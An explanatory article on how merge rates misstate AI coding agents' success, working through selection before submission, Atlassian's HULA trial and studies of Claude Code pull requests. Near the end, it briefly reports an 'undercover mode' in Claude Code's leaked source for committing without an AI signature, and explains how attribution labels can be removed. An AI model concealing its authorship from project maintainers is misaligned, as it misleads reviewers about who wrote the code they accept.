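# Measuring the success rate of AI coding agents from pull requests

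## What a pull request merge rate counts and what it leaves out

AI coding agents are programs that use large language models to carry out software tasks described in ordinary language. They read a project's files, change them and run the project's tests. The best known include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and Devin. A pull request is a set of code changes that an author submits for review, and merging it adds them to the project's main code. An agentic pull request is one in which an agent wrote all or most of the code. Researchers and companies often rate agents by merge rate, which is the number of merged pull requests divided by the number of pull requests counted.

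The merge rate is appealing because it is based on decisions real projects made about real code. But it only covers work submitted as a pull request. If a developer asks an agent for a fix, reads the result and discards it without opening a pull request, the merge rate excludes that failure. How much this matters depends on how often it happens, which pull request data alone cannot show.

### From a task to merged code

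A developer usually starts with a prompt that describes a bug or assigns the agent an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of bugs and requested features. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main code, and returns a diff showing the lines it would add and remove. The developer can read the diff, run the code, ask for another try, edit the code by hand or give up on it. At some point the developer or the agent commits the changes, which saves them as a dated snapshot with a short message, and one of them opens a pull request.

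According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the pull request page holds the discussion and reviews, the commits, the automated test results and the changed files. An author can open a draft pull request, which nobody can merge until the author marks it ready. A pull request stays open until somebody merges it or closes it without merging.

Products differ in how much work is screened before a pull request exists, and a single product can change. Until 31 March 2026, giving a task to Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, meant opening a pull request. Now, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), Copilot can work on a branch alone, and the user reads the full diff before deciding whether to create a pull request. A bad result that would once have ended as a closed pull request can now be discarded without one, so Copilot's merge rate could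 have risen that spring without any change in the quality of its code. Tasks from planning tools such as Jira or Linear still go straight to a pull request, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, so a single merge rate for Copilot now mixes screened and unscreened work.

### Why researchers count pull requests anyway

Anyone can read the pull requests on open projects. Each has a date, and most end with an outcome that someone responsible for the project chose. Work inside a code editor leaves much less of a record. GitHub's documentation describes the decisions in such sessions as untracked and lost unless the developer commits them. GitHub's usage metrics also show companies that use Copilot how many pull requests the cloud agent created and how many of those were merged.

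Collecting the data can be simple. Willison (2025), in *aavetis/PRarena*, described a script by Albert Avetisian that searched GitHub every three hours for pull requests credited to each agent and charted a "success rate" for each. Academic studies often use AIDev, a public dataset of agentic pull requests. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), its curated part holds 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories (projects' stores of code) with more than 100 stars. These pull requests all date from between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025, so results from this dataset describe the agents of that period, not those of late 2026.

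The number of agent-drafted pull requests has since grown far beyond any research sample. In September 2026, 110 million pull requests on GitHub started with an agent's first draft, about six times as many as in March. They made up more than 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March. These figures come from GitHub's yearly report on its own platform, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). *Octoverse* totals generally include both private and public repositories.

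GitHub's 40% is a share of pull requests, not of lines of code. Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub treats the figure as a minimum, because it covers only agents the company can detect. A person may also have rewritten all of an agent's "first draft" afterwards. Because the figure records only where pull requests started, it doesn't show whether the code was any good.

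Researchers also have trouble detecting which pull requests came from agents. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, but Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. Researchers have to identify those by a signature, such as a line in the commit message crediting the agent, and developers or vendors can remove it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) therefore treats its absolute counts as lower bounds and its rates as true only of the pull requests it could attribute. Missing signatures could bias a merge rate in either direction: the visible rate is too low if developers tend to strip them from code they have carefully reworked, and may be too high if they strip them from code they are embarrassed about.

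Some finished work never passes through a pull request, so a task without one hasn't necessarily failed. Projects can turn pull requests off, and newer tools let developers integrate an agent's changes without them. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) warns that these projects and changes disappear from pull request datasets, and that the remaining sample is biased if the projects that leave differ systematically from those that stay.

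### Five things to divide by

The number of merged pull requests can sit on top of several different denominators. From the widest to the narrowest:

- Eligible tasks: everything in a project that an agent could have taken on. Developers choose which of these to hand over, and the choice affects the result. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, found that projects merged 82.1% of agents' documentation changes but 66.1% of their new features. An agent that mostly writes documentation will look better than it is.
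- Attempts: the tasks somebody gave to an agent, whether or not anything came of them. Outside the companies that run the agents, this number is hard to get. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agent sessions on GitHub's servers, is a partial remedy, because it includes sessions that fail. Nearly all of them are Copilot's.
- Generated outputs: the pieces of code that came back. One attempt can produce none, for instance when Copilot hits its limit of 59 minutes per session and stops. It can also produce several, if the developer asks again.
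- Submitted pull requests: every one that somebody opened, including those still waiting for a decision.
- Closed pull requests: only those with a final outcome, merged or not.

The merge rate among submitted pull requests is easy to confuse with the merge rate among closed ones, and the gap between them can be large. If a project receives ten pull requests, merges six, rejects two and leaves two open, the merge rate is 60% among those submitted and 75% among those closed.

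Researchers sometimes narrow the sample further. Pinna and colleagues began with the 33,596 curated AIDev pull requests and kept only those that were closed, came from repositories with permissive licences, and had a comment or review from someone other than the creator. That left 7,156, of which 69.3% were merged. The filter is reasonable because a merge that nobody else looked at is weak evidence of quality. But it also excludes many pull requests, since only 39.7% of agentic pull requests in the full curated set drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's.

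### Submission rate times merge rate

Two of the denominators, attempts and submitted pull requests, connect in a simple way. Let *s* be the submission rate, the share of attempts that led to a pull request. Let *m* be the merge rate, here with open pull requests in the denominator. The end-to-end success rate *e*, merged pull requests divided by attempts, is then

*e* = *s* × *m*

because the number of submitted pull requests cancels out: (submitted ÷ attempts) × (merged ÷ submitted) = merged ÷ attempts.

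Consider two invented agents. Each gets 100 tasks, and none of their pull requests remains open at the end.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Submitted pull requests | 90 | 40 |
| Merged pull requests | 54 | 34 |
| Submission rate *s* | 90% | 40% |
| Merge rate *m* | 60% | 85% |
| End-to-end success rate *e* | 54% | 34% |

Agent Y's merge rate is 25 percentage points higher than agent X's, but X completes 20 more tasks. A leaderboard based on merge rate would rank Y first, although X would be the better choice for a manager who wanted to clear a backlog.

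X and Y could even be the same agent. Suppose X's users became stricter and held back 50 of the 90 outputs they had submitted, including 30 that reviewers would have rejected and 20 that they would have merged. That leaves 40 pull requests, 34 of them merged, which matches Y's record. The merge rate rises from 60% to 85%, although the agent hasn't changed and 20 usable outputs have been lost. This is selection before submission, in which developers discard outputs they judge unsuitable before opening a pull request. In real deployments, the gap between the merge rate and the share of assigned work that gets merged can be wider than in this invented example. When Atlassian tried its HULA agent on its own software issues, engineers merged 59% of the pull requests, but only about 8% of the assigned issues ended in a merged pull request.

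The identity holds only when each attempt yields at most one pull request. Copilot's cloud agent can open just one per task, but a developer who dislikes the result can close it and assign the task again. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026), which covers 7,581 Copilot pull requests with public session records, notes that developers may have to guide the agent across several editions of a pull request. If only the third edition merges, the merge rate for that task is one in three, even though the task was completed. A success rate per task requires linking the editions and counting the task once.

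### What the discarded outputs might have been worth

Neither *m* nor *e* is the share of the agent's outputs that were good enough to merge. For that one would also need to know about the outputs nobody submitted. Suppose for simplicity that each attempt produces one output, and let *u* be the share of the discarded outputs that reviewers would have accepted. The acceptable share of all outputs, *a*, is then

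*a* = *s*·*m* + (1 − *s*)·*u*

The first term is the work that projects merged, and the second is the acceptable work that nobody submitted. Since *u* is a share, it lies between 0 and 1, and those two extremes give the range that the data allow. For Y the formula is 0.34 + 0.60*u*, so between 34% and 94% of its outputs were acceptable. For X it is 0.54 + 0.10*u*, or 54% to 64%. The width of each range equals the share of attempts that nobody submitted.

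The ranges overlap, so the table doesn't show which agent writes better code. Y is better if reviewers would have accepted more than half of its discarded outputs, and X is better if they would have accepted fewer than a third of them. Between a third and a half, the answer depends on how many of X's ten discarded outputs they would have accepted.

Records that include failed sessions can narrow the range. If session logs showed that 15 of Y's 60 missing tasks had timed out with no code, those 15 could not have been acceptable, and Y's upper limit would drop from 94% to 79%.

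An assumption about developers narrows it too. People presumably discard the worse outputs and submit the better ones, so it is natural to suppose that discarded work is on average no better than submitted work: *u* ≤ *m*. Replacing *u* with *m* in the formula then gives

*a* ≤ *s*·*m* + (1 − *s*)·*m* = *m*

and the merge rate becomes an upper bound. At most 85% of Y's outputs were acceptable, and at most 60% of X's. The lower bounds stay where they were, which leaves X with a range of six points and Y with one of 51. Where *s* is unknown, as it is for anyone who has only the pull requests, the merge rate is a ceiling with no useful floor beneath it.

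The assumption that unsubmitted work is worse than submitted work can fail whenever something other than poor quality decides what developers leave out of pull requests. A developer may drop sound work because the feature it belonged to is no longer wanted, or may ask an agent for three solutions to one problem and submit only one, even though all three are fine. The unsubmitted work may even be better than the submitted work if developers put small, plainly correct changes straight into the main code and open pull requests only for doubtful changes on which they want a second opinion.

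A few such cases don't break the bound, because the assumption concerns averages. More than 51 of Y's 60 discarded outputs would have to be acceptable before its true share rose above 85%. If developers discarded outputs for reasons unrelated to quality, *u* would be close to *m* and the merge rate would be about right. The bound fails only if the discarded outputs are better on average than the submitted ones. That seems unlikely in most teams, but this is a claim about how people work that can't be tested with pull request data.

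A merge rate treats reviewers' decisions as the test of acceptable code, but reviewers also reject working code for reasons of their own. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests it examined reflected a clear failure by the agent.

### Good output and useful output

People use the merge rate to judge both how good an agent's output is and how much use developers get out of the agent. Missing data distort these two judgments in different directions.

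Developers choose which agent code to submit, which makes the agent's code look better than it is. Reviewers see only what was submitted, so their decisions partly reflect the developer's judgement. Tracking the code for longer does not remove this problem. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracks how soon people modify merged agent code, and it restricts its findings to code that passed review.

The merge rate can understate how useful an agent's work is. A developer posting as frognumber gave an example in a 2025 Hacker News discussion, *Tracking Copilot vs. Codex vs. Cursor vs. Devin PR Performance*. The developer never opened a pull request when Codex produced nonsense, which is another instance of the selection problem. Of the pull requests that were opened, some merged unchanged, some needed changes by hand, and some served only as a source of ideas. In one case Codex had made "the wrong changes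 in all the right places", and the developer still found it easier to work from those than to start from nothing. Neither the merge rate nor *e* counts this kind of help. Researchers can measure it, though, as the PatchTrack study did for code and ideas that developers took from ChatGPT.

Another participant, osigurdson, replied that a merge is a high but reasonable bar, because merged code has fairly clearly created some value, while unmerged code may or may not have. That would make the end-to-end success rate a cautious minimum for usefulness. But even this minimum is shaky, because a merge can hide a lot of human labour. A user of Google's agent Jules wrote in the same discussion of having merged pull requests that started out terrible, after fixing all the mistakes. If the fixing took longer than writing the code would have, the merge counts as a success even though the agent took more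 of its user's time than it saved. These remarks come from a few anonymous programmers, so they are evidence that such things happen, but not of how often. Nadi's data give a rough sense of scale for one agent. No human intervened in 58% of the Copilot pull requests, and in the other 42% somebody gave feedback or added commits of their own.

The plain merge rate is the right number for a maintainer, someone who looks after a project and decides what goes into it, because maintainers only have to deal with the pull requests that arrive. Reviewers turned down 36 pull requests from agent X and six from agent Y. A project short of reviewers may well prefer Y, even though Y finishes fewer tasks.

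Human programmers discard drafts too. A programmer may write a function three times and submit only the third version, or abandon an approach after an afternoon, and the discarded work never appears in a pull request. The merge rate of human pull requests therefore also depends on an unknown submission rate, and the same formulas apply. Developers probably discard agents' work more freely than their own, because rejecting an agent's draft may take a few minutes of reading, while discarding their own can mean losing a day's work. Pull requests that researchers classify as human may also contain undisclosed code from an agent. If human pull requests merge ten percentage points more often than agentic ones, the human code may be better, or people may have discarded more of their own bad drafts before submitting.

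## Atlassian's HULA: from 663 assigned issues to 56 merged pull requests

HULA, short for "human-in-the-loop LLM-based agents", is a coding agent that the software company Atlassian built and tried out on its own staff in 2024. Atlassian logged each step up to and including the pull request, so the trial has figures for attempts that outsiders normally have to guess at. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and its results. Seven of the ten authors work at Atlassian, which now sells a successor to HULA, but the paper reports unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. HULA ran on GPT-4, a model far behind those of late 2026, so its success rates are mostly of historical interest, but the gaps between them are worth examining closely.

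### An engineer's approval at every stage

Atlassian's engineers keep track of their issues in Jira, the company's own task-management product. HULA appears inside an issue's page and takes the engineer through four stages:

1. Task set-up. The engineer picks an issue and the code repository it concerns.
2. Planning. HULA lists the files it considers relevant, and the engineer can correct the list. HULA then drafts a plan of what to change in each file. The engineer can edit the plan, ask for a new one with extra instructions, or approve it.
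3. Coding. HULA writes the changes and runs them through compilers and linters, which are programs that catch errors in code. It revises until the checks pass or it runs out of tries. The engineer reads the result and can ask for another version.
4. Pull request. An engineer who is happy with the code raises a pull request on Bitbucket, Atlassian's code-hosting service, and colleagues review it. The engineer can instead make a new branch from the generated code and edit it before opening a pull request.

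The engineer who asked for the code therefore approves both the plan and the code before anyone else reviews the HULA pull request. They can stop the work at either step.

Atlassian first gave HULA to 45 engineers on two teams, mostly to fix the interface. In early July 2024 it extended access to 260 practitioners (the paper's word for engineers and the few others who used it), and by mid-September 2,600 had access. Over those roughly two months, HULA was available on more than 22,000 eligible issues, and practitioners used it on 663 of them.

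Somebody tried HULA on 3% of the 22,000 eligible issues. This figure measures adoption, which depends on who had heard of the tool, who had time to learn it and which tasks looked suitable. Many of the 2,600 had access for only the last few weeks. The 22,000 is the wrong denominator for a success rate, because HULA can't have failed at issues nobody asked it to work on. Dividing the 56 merged pull requests by 22,000 gives about 0.25%, and that figure would have halved, with no change in the agent, if Atlassian had opened HULA to twice as many issues and nobody new had tried it.

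The choice of issues still affects how to interpret the success rate. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA*, the company's own account of the project, says that the engineer chooses "a simple Jira work item" at the first stage. If engineers mostly chose simple items, HULA would probably have done worse on the other 21,000 or so issues than on the 663 they gave it.

### Where the other 607 issues went

The last column of this table divides the same 56 merged pull requests by the number of issues that reached each stage.

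| Stage reached | Issues | Share of the previous stage | Merged, as a share of this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner asked HULA for a plan | 663 | – | 8% |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% | 11% |
| Practitioner approved the plan | 433 | 82% | 13% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% | 15% |
| Practitioner raised a pull request | 95 | 25% | 59% |
| Pull request merged | 56 | 59% | – |

HULA's success rate was 59% per pull request, 15% per piece of generated code and 8% per issue attempted. The submission rate was 95 out of 663, or 14%, and multiplying it by the 59% merge rate gives the 8%. The multiplication works because Atlassian counted each issue once, however often the engineer had the code regenerated.

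Of the 663 issues, 607 ended without a recorded merge. Only 39 of those reached a pull request, so Bitbucket's pull request records alone would omit the other 568, or 94% of the issues without a recorded merge. The largest group of omitted issues was the 281 for which HULA produced code but no pull request followed. HULA failed to produce a plan for 136 issues and failed to produce code for 57, and practitioners didn't approve the plan for the remaining 94.

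The 59% is also the least certain number in the table. It is based on only 95 pull requests, so its margin of error from chance alone is about ten percentage points either way, against about two for the 8%. The 95 are all the pull requests raised, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues label the 39 that weren't merged "non-merged", whether they were rejected or still waiting for a decision. If ten of the 39 were still open, the merge rate among closed pull requests would be 66%.

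HULA's failures to produce anything are a little surprising, since it had produced code for all 369 past Atlassian issues in tests before the rollout. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the test issues were finished work with a pull request attached, so each certainly required a code change. Some of the live issues may not have required one, or may have been too vague to act on.

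The 82% approval rate for plans seems to be weaker evidence that HULA plans well than Takerngsaksiri and colleagues take it to be. Approving a plan takes one click and commits the engineer only to looking at some code, and the engineer may have rewritten the plan first. In the survey that followed, only 41% of users agreed that HULA's planned changes matched the issue description accurately. Raising a pull request is a more serious step, because colleagues will spend time on it and see who raised it. Engineers did this for a quarter of the issues for which HULA had generated code.

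### How much of the generated code was acceptable

Reviewers merged the code for 56 of the 376 issues with code, so at least 15% of the agent's output was acceptable. The upper limit is (56 + 281) ÷ 376, or 90%, because the code that nobody submitted, for 281 issues, could all have been acceptable. That range is too wide to be much use. If the unsubmitted code was on average no better than the submitted code, the upper limit falls to the merge rate of the submitted code, which was 59%.

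The true share could be above 59% only if reviewers would have accepted at least 166 of the 281 pieces of code that practitioners held back. Some practitioners surely held back good code, but it is hard to believe that they did so that often when reviewers merged only 59% of the code they did submit.

The test on past issues gives a rough idea of where in the range the answer might lie. The researchers ran HULA without human help on those 369 issues, which came from 94 repositories, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting code with what Atlassian's engineers had written. GPT-4 scored each pair from 1 (no similarity) to 4, and 30% of issues got a 3 or a 4. No developer had picked the better outputs first, so selection before submission can't have inflated this number.

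But similarity is an imperfect measure of quality, since a correct solution that differs from the engineer's would score badly and a near copy with one fatal mistake could score well. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects that come with tests, GPT-4 rated 45% of HULA's solutions as highly similar to the human ones, but only 31% passed all the tests. Atlassian's own issues had no tests to run, though GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.7 with those that engineers gave on a sample of 203 issues. The live trial also differed in that engineers could correct the plan before HULA wrote any code. The 30% is therefore weak evidence that the acceptable share was well above 15% and well below 59%.

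HULA later improved. In *Human-In-The-Loop Software Development Agents*, a short follow-up by the same team, Pasuksmit, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (2025) report that the newer version scored 37.2% on the SWE-bench Verified tests and 38.5% for high similarity on internal issues. They also say that GPT-4's scores fluctuate too much to detect improvements of one or two points, and that a pass/fail test can't show how close a wrong solution came. They didn't repeat the count of issues from first click to merge, so how much the newer version raised the 8% is unknown.

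### What dropping out meant

The paper counts a practitioner as dropping out of an issue if they "did not proceed to the next step in the HULA workflow", whatever the reason. This would cover an engineer who read the code, found it wrong and deleted it, someone who tried HULA out of curiosity and never meant to submit anything, and someone who copied the useful part of the code into their own editor.

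The paper's definitions suggest that Atlassian didn't credit HULA with a pull request if the engineer took the branch option at the fourth stage, fixed the code by hand and then opened the pull request from their own machine. The "raised PR rate" covers issues for which practitioners "clicked to raise" a pull request, and the interface offered checking out a branch as the alternative. Read literally, these definitions put the engineer's issue among the 281 with no raised pull request.

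The 95 and the 56 probably leave out work from edited branches, though some of the paper's wording leaves doubt. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues call the merged pull requests "HULA-assisted" and describe the 95 as containing HULA-generated code, which could include edited branches if Atlassian had traced them. But the paper doesn't mention any such tracing and gives no count of branches.

If so, the 8% is a minimum for how often HULA's code reached a main codebase in some form. If engineers branched from 28 of the 281, about a tenth, and got all 28 merged after editing, the end-to-end success rate would rise from 8% to 13%. With 70 such branches, it would be 19%. The published data don't rule out either number.

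The 59% upper limit on acceptable code is safer because it applies to the code as HULA wrote it. Engineers who made a branch to fix the code had usually decided that it wasn't ready, so these cases count against the quality of HULA's output, though they are also evidence that it was useful.

The survey gives some idea of how common this middle ground was. In September 2024 the researchers invited 146 people who had taken HULA through to generated code at least once, and 109 answered. Of these, 61% agreed that they could easily understand the code and modify it to solve the issue, but only 33% agreed that the code accurately solved the issue. So at least 28% of respondents, about 30 people, found the code easy to work with but didn't agree that it accurately solved the issue. It would be odd to submit such code unchanged or to throw it away.

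An issue that drops out before the merge isn't necessarily a failure, because HULA may still have helped an engineer get started before they wrote the final version alone. Asked about benefits in the survey, 24 of the 83 respondents mentioned saving time and effort, and 16 said HULA had helped them start on a plan or on code.

It would be just as wrong to count the 281 as unlogged successes. Of the respondents, 67% disagreed that the generated code was complete and fully addressed the issue, and 54% disagreed that it was free of defects and met requirements such as speed and security. When asked about difficulties, 25 of 88 people named code that didn't work correctly and 17 named incomplete changes.

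Some issues probably dropped out more because of the tool than because of the code. Fourteen people complained about the workflow, particularly how hard it was to go back and change an earlier stage. An engineer who saw from the finished code that the plan had missed a file might well have given up on HULA and made the last change by hand. Another fourteen disliked having to write detailed issue descriptions. Atlassian's teams settle a lot in meetings and chats, and the median issue in the internal test set was 75 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), compared with 295 in SWE-bench Verified.

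The survey doesn't show how the 281 divide up. Each respondent gave one general rating, however many issues they had tried, and 88 of the 109 had used HULA to generate code no more than three times. People whose attempts had all ended at the planning stage weren't invited. The survey also had no question about what people had done with code they didn't submit, which would have resolved the uncertainty about the branches.

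### What Atlassian has published since

Atlassian has not published another full count. *Introducing HULA* reports that HULA had by then merged about 900 pull requests, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Those merges would have taken more than 10,000 attempts if the end-to-end success rate was still 8%, or about 3,000 if it had risen to 30%. The post repeats the percentages for the separate stages of the 2024 trial but omits the overall 8%, which readers would have to calculate by multiplying five numbers. It also says that GPT-4 rated HULA's code highly similar to human code in 45% of cases. That figure is from SWE-bench, and the post omits the corresponding 30% for Atlassian's own issues.

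Atlassian trained a small statistical model to predict which issues suit an agent, using logs from its Rovo Dev agent, whose Jira version follows HULA's four stages. It labelled an issue "positive" if the developer had raised and merged the pull request and "negative" otherwise. Every drop-out therefore counted as a failure in the training data, possibly including cases where an engineer had branched the code, fixed it and shipped it. Atlassian reports about 97% precision on unsuitable issues and about 50% recall on suitable ones, meaning that about 97% of the issues the model classified as unsuitable had been labelled negative, and that it identified about half of the positives.

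The 97% is less impressive than it sounds. In the 2024 data, calling every single issue unsuitable would have been right 92% of the time. But the two figures together put a limit on the success rate that Atlassian didn't publish. Let *p* be the share of issues that ended in a merge. The model missed half of them, so a share 0.5*p* of all issues were successes that it called unsuitable. The issues it called unsuitable can't have been more than 1 − 0.5*p* of the total, because it put the other half of the successes in the suitable group. Only 3% of the issues it called unsuitable were in fact successes, which gives

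0.5*p* ≤ 0.03 × (1 − 0.5*p*)

and so *p* is at most about 6%. This should be taken loosely. Atlassian rounded both figures, and one point more or less on the precision moves the limit by about two points. The calculation also fails if the company tested the model on a sample with a different mix of successes and failures from the full log. Still, it suggests that the end-to-end rate for the later agent was no higher than in 2024, at least when every drop-out counts as a failure.

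Atlassian's newer reports mostly use other denominators. One Atlassian team used an agent to remove old feature flags (switches in the code that turn a feature on or off) and counted how many pull requests needed no manual code changes. The count was 5 out of 9 at first and 8 out of 9 after the team rewrote the agent's instructions. Later, the agent cleaned up 29 of 31 flags without intervention. This measure is stricter than counting merges because it excludes code that a person had to repair, which the HULA log did not record. But the numbers are small, and the team had picked a repetitive task and tuned the agent to it. In another post, Atlassian reports more than 500 merged flag clean-ups in 70 days, again without a count of attempts.

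The same post describes a case where an attempt should end without a pull request. Atlassian's Jira team has an agent investigate reports of flaky tests, which are automated tests that pass and fail unpredictably. If a report is a false alarm, the agent comments on the issue and stops. Under the 2024 rules, this would count as a drop-out even though the agent did its job.

Pull requests also appear earlier in the workflow now. One engineer, writing for Atlassian, describes opening and merging more than a hundred pull requests in two weeks with Rovo Dev in Jira. The engineer sends most tasks straight to a draft pull request and reads the code there. In HULA's 2024 workflow, engineers read the code before a pull request was opened. If all 376 pieces of code in the HULA trial had automatically become draft pull requests, and practitioners had made the same decisions about them, the merge rate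 would have been 15% instead of 59%.

Atlassian now reports company-wide results per repository and per developer. *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* (software development life cycle) compares repositories that adopted Rovo Dev with similar ones that didn't, 3,400 in all. The adopters merged 19% more pull requests per month. Matching similar repositories makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but teams that choose to adopt an agent may differ in ways the matching missed, and a team can also merge more pull requests by making each one smaller. Atlassian's own developers average 2.15 "Rovo Dev assisted" merged pull requests a week. A pull request counts as assisted if Rovo Dev wrote or reviewed the code, so the figure includes code that people wrote themselves. Neither number measures how often the agent succeeds at a task, because neither includes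 the tasks it failed.

The records needed for that rate probably exist. In July 2026 Atlassian added a coding agent to every paid Jira plan, along with a view that shows which agent sessions are stuck, waiting for review or complete. It also offers customers an estimate of AI cost per pull request. If that estimate includes spending on failed sessions, those failures would at least raise it.

In September 2026 Atlassian announced "agent loops", which search a team's backlog for well-defined issues that nobody has taken, hand them to the agent and open pull requests. In 2024 an engineer had to choose each issue, which is why 22,000 eligible issues led to only 663 attempts. With a loop running, the agent can attempt an eligible issue without anybody choosing it, so the success rate on eligible issues would reflect the agent's performance as well as adoption.

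## Claude Code on GitHub: an 83.8% merge rate and how much was revised

Researchers who study a commercial agent from outside have no log like Atlassian's and see only the pull requests that carry some mark of the agent. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 567 closed pull requests that developers had made with Anthropic's Claude Code, and found that open-source projects had merged 83.8% of them. The comparable figure for HULA is 59% per pull request. People outside Anthropic can't calculate Claude Code's equivalent of HULA's 8% because they don't know how many tasks developers gave it.

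### From 797 pull requests to 567

Claude Code runs in a terminal on the developer's machine. When asked to open a pull request, it also writes the description and by default adds the words "Generated with Claude Code". Watanabe and colleagues searched GitHub for that text in pull requests submitted between 24 February 2025, the day Anthropic released the tool, and 30 April. They limited the search to repositories with at least 10 stars and found 797 pull requests.

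The researchers dropped 54 Claude Code pull requests that were still open. They then looked for an equal number of pull requests that the same people had written in the same repositories without the agent, going back as far as April 2024 when necessary. They dropped another 176 Claude Code pull requests because they couldn't find enough human ones to match. That left 567 pull requests of each kind, from 157 repositories.

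| | Claude Code | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Closed pull requests | 567 | 567 |
| Merged | 475 (83.8%) | 516 (91.0%) |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Merged with a single commit | 261 (54.9% of merged) | 302 (58.5% of merged) |

The seven-percentage-point gap in merge rate is statistically significant, but the differences in merge time and single-commit share are not.

Matching by author is the best feature of this design. Projects merge a regular contributor's work more readily than a stranger's, and here the same developers submitted both the Claude Code and the human pull requests. But the tasks aren't matched. Among merged pull requests that the researchers classified by hand, 18.8% of Claude Code's involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones, and 22.1% involved documentation, compared with 14.0%, so developers seem to have kept some kinds of work for themselves.

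The two groups of pull requests are also only loosely matched in time. Only 238 of the 567 human pull requests date from the same nine weeks as the Claude Code ones. Projects merged 87.0% of those 238, so they must have merged about 94% of the older ones. Using only the 238 shrinks the gap between human and Claude Code merge rates from seven percentage points to three, which could be chance in samples of this size. Watanabe and colleagues take the 87.0% as a sign that their findings are robust, but it also makes it less certain that Claude Code's pull requests did worse than human ones.

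A median of about an hour from opening to merging leaves little time for a second person to read the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a median for agentic pull requests of roughly 20 minutes in May 2025, rising to two or three hours by early 2026. This was shorter than the human median in every month. Watanabe and colleagues found no such difference, possibly because the same people wrote both sets of pull requests.

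The paper reporting the 83.8% merge rate describes the merged pull requests as accepted by project maintainers, which suggests an independent check, but often there may not have been one. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agentic pull requests, some of them Claude Code's. Usually, one developer read the code and nobody else on the project saw it. If that developer also ran Claude Code, the merge only repeats the decision they made by opening the pull request.

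### How far the filters can move the rate

The 83.8% merge rate covers only closed pull requests, so it excludes the 54 that were still open. If the 176 dropped pull requests were merged at the same rate as the rest, projects merged about 622 of the 743 closed ones. Counting the 54 open ones as unmerged lowers the rate to 78% (622 of 797). If projects later merged all 54, the rate would be 85%.

The 176 are a bigger source of doubt, because there are more of them and the paper doesn't give their outcomes.

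| If projects merged this share of the 176 | Merge rate among the 743 closed | Merge rate among all 797, open ones unmerged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 78.1% | 72.8% |
| 83.8%, like the rest | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| All | 87.6% | 81.7% |

The first and last rows are extremes that nobody should expect, but it is hard to say whether the dropped group's merge rate was above or below 83.8%. The developers in this group had written too few pull requests by hand in the same repository over the previous year. Some were presumably newcomers whose first contribution came from Claude Code, and projects tend to be wary of newcomers. Others may have been owners of small projects who had given nearly all their coding to the agent and would have merged nearly all of it.

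The 10-star minimum probably lowers the rate a little. It removes the many tiny repositories where one person opens and merges everything.

### What developers could do before opening a pull request

These corrections don't address the larger problem, which is that developers choose which outputs to submit. With Claude Code, they do this on their own machines, so outsiders can't count the discarded outputs the way Atlassian counted the 281 pieces of HULA's code that never reached a pull request.

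The merge rate is compatible with very different end-to-end success rates. The success rate was about 75% if developers opened pull requests for 90% of the tasks they gave to Claude Code, but about 25% if they did so for only 30%. A researcher searching GitHub would have found the same 567 pull requests in either case.

Pull request counts also miss good code when developers push Claude's changes straight to the main branch. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that Claude Code tends to leave traces in commits, whereas Codex submits its work through pull requests. Their search of GitHub on 20 October 2025 found about 2.7 million commits crediting Anthropic's email address. PRarena, Avetisian's tracker of merge rates, had no figure for Claude Code at that point, although Robbes and colleagues had found it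 to be the most widely adopted agent.

Commits made with an agent can also lack a credit. *Agentic Much?* (2026), by the same team, found agent-credited commits in only 61% of projects that contained an agent's configuration or instruction files. In some of the other 39%, developers had probably tried an agent and given up. In the rest, they were using one without crediting it in their commits. The researchers couldn't tell how many projects were in each group.

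### Missing labels

Watanabe and colleagues searched pull request descriptions for one line of text, so they would have missed a developer who let Claude write all the code but typed the description by hand.

Developers can also switch the line off. By October 2025, Anthropic's documentation listed a setting, on by default, to name Claude in commits and pull requests. Companies can fix such settings so that employees can't override them, so one administrator could hide a whole company's Claude Code work from a search like this. *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits* (Velazquez, 2026) shows how to remove the commit credit and the pull request line separately, or reword them. Anthropic also had a use for unlabelled commits, since the tool contained an "undercover mode" for committing to public repositories without a signature, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article about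 its leaked source code.

Missing labels bias the merge rate only if merged and unmerged pull requests lose them at different rates. Let *m* be the true merge rate of all pull requests written with Claude Code, *j* the share of the merged ones that have the label, and *k* the share of the unmerged ones that have it. A researcher who searches for the label will find a merge rate of

*mj* ÷ (*mj* + (1 − *m*)*k*)

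If the same share of merged and unmerged pull requests have the label, the researcher will find the true merge rate, however few pull requests are labelled. But suppose the true rate is 80%, and half of the merged pull requests have the label while three quarters of the unmerged ones do. The researcher will then find a merge rate of 73%. If instead three quarters of the merged pull requests and half of the unmerged ones have the label, the researcher will find 86%.

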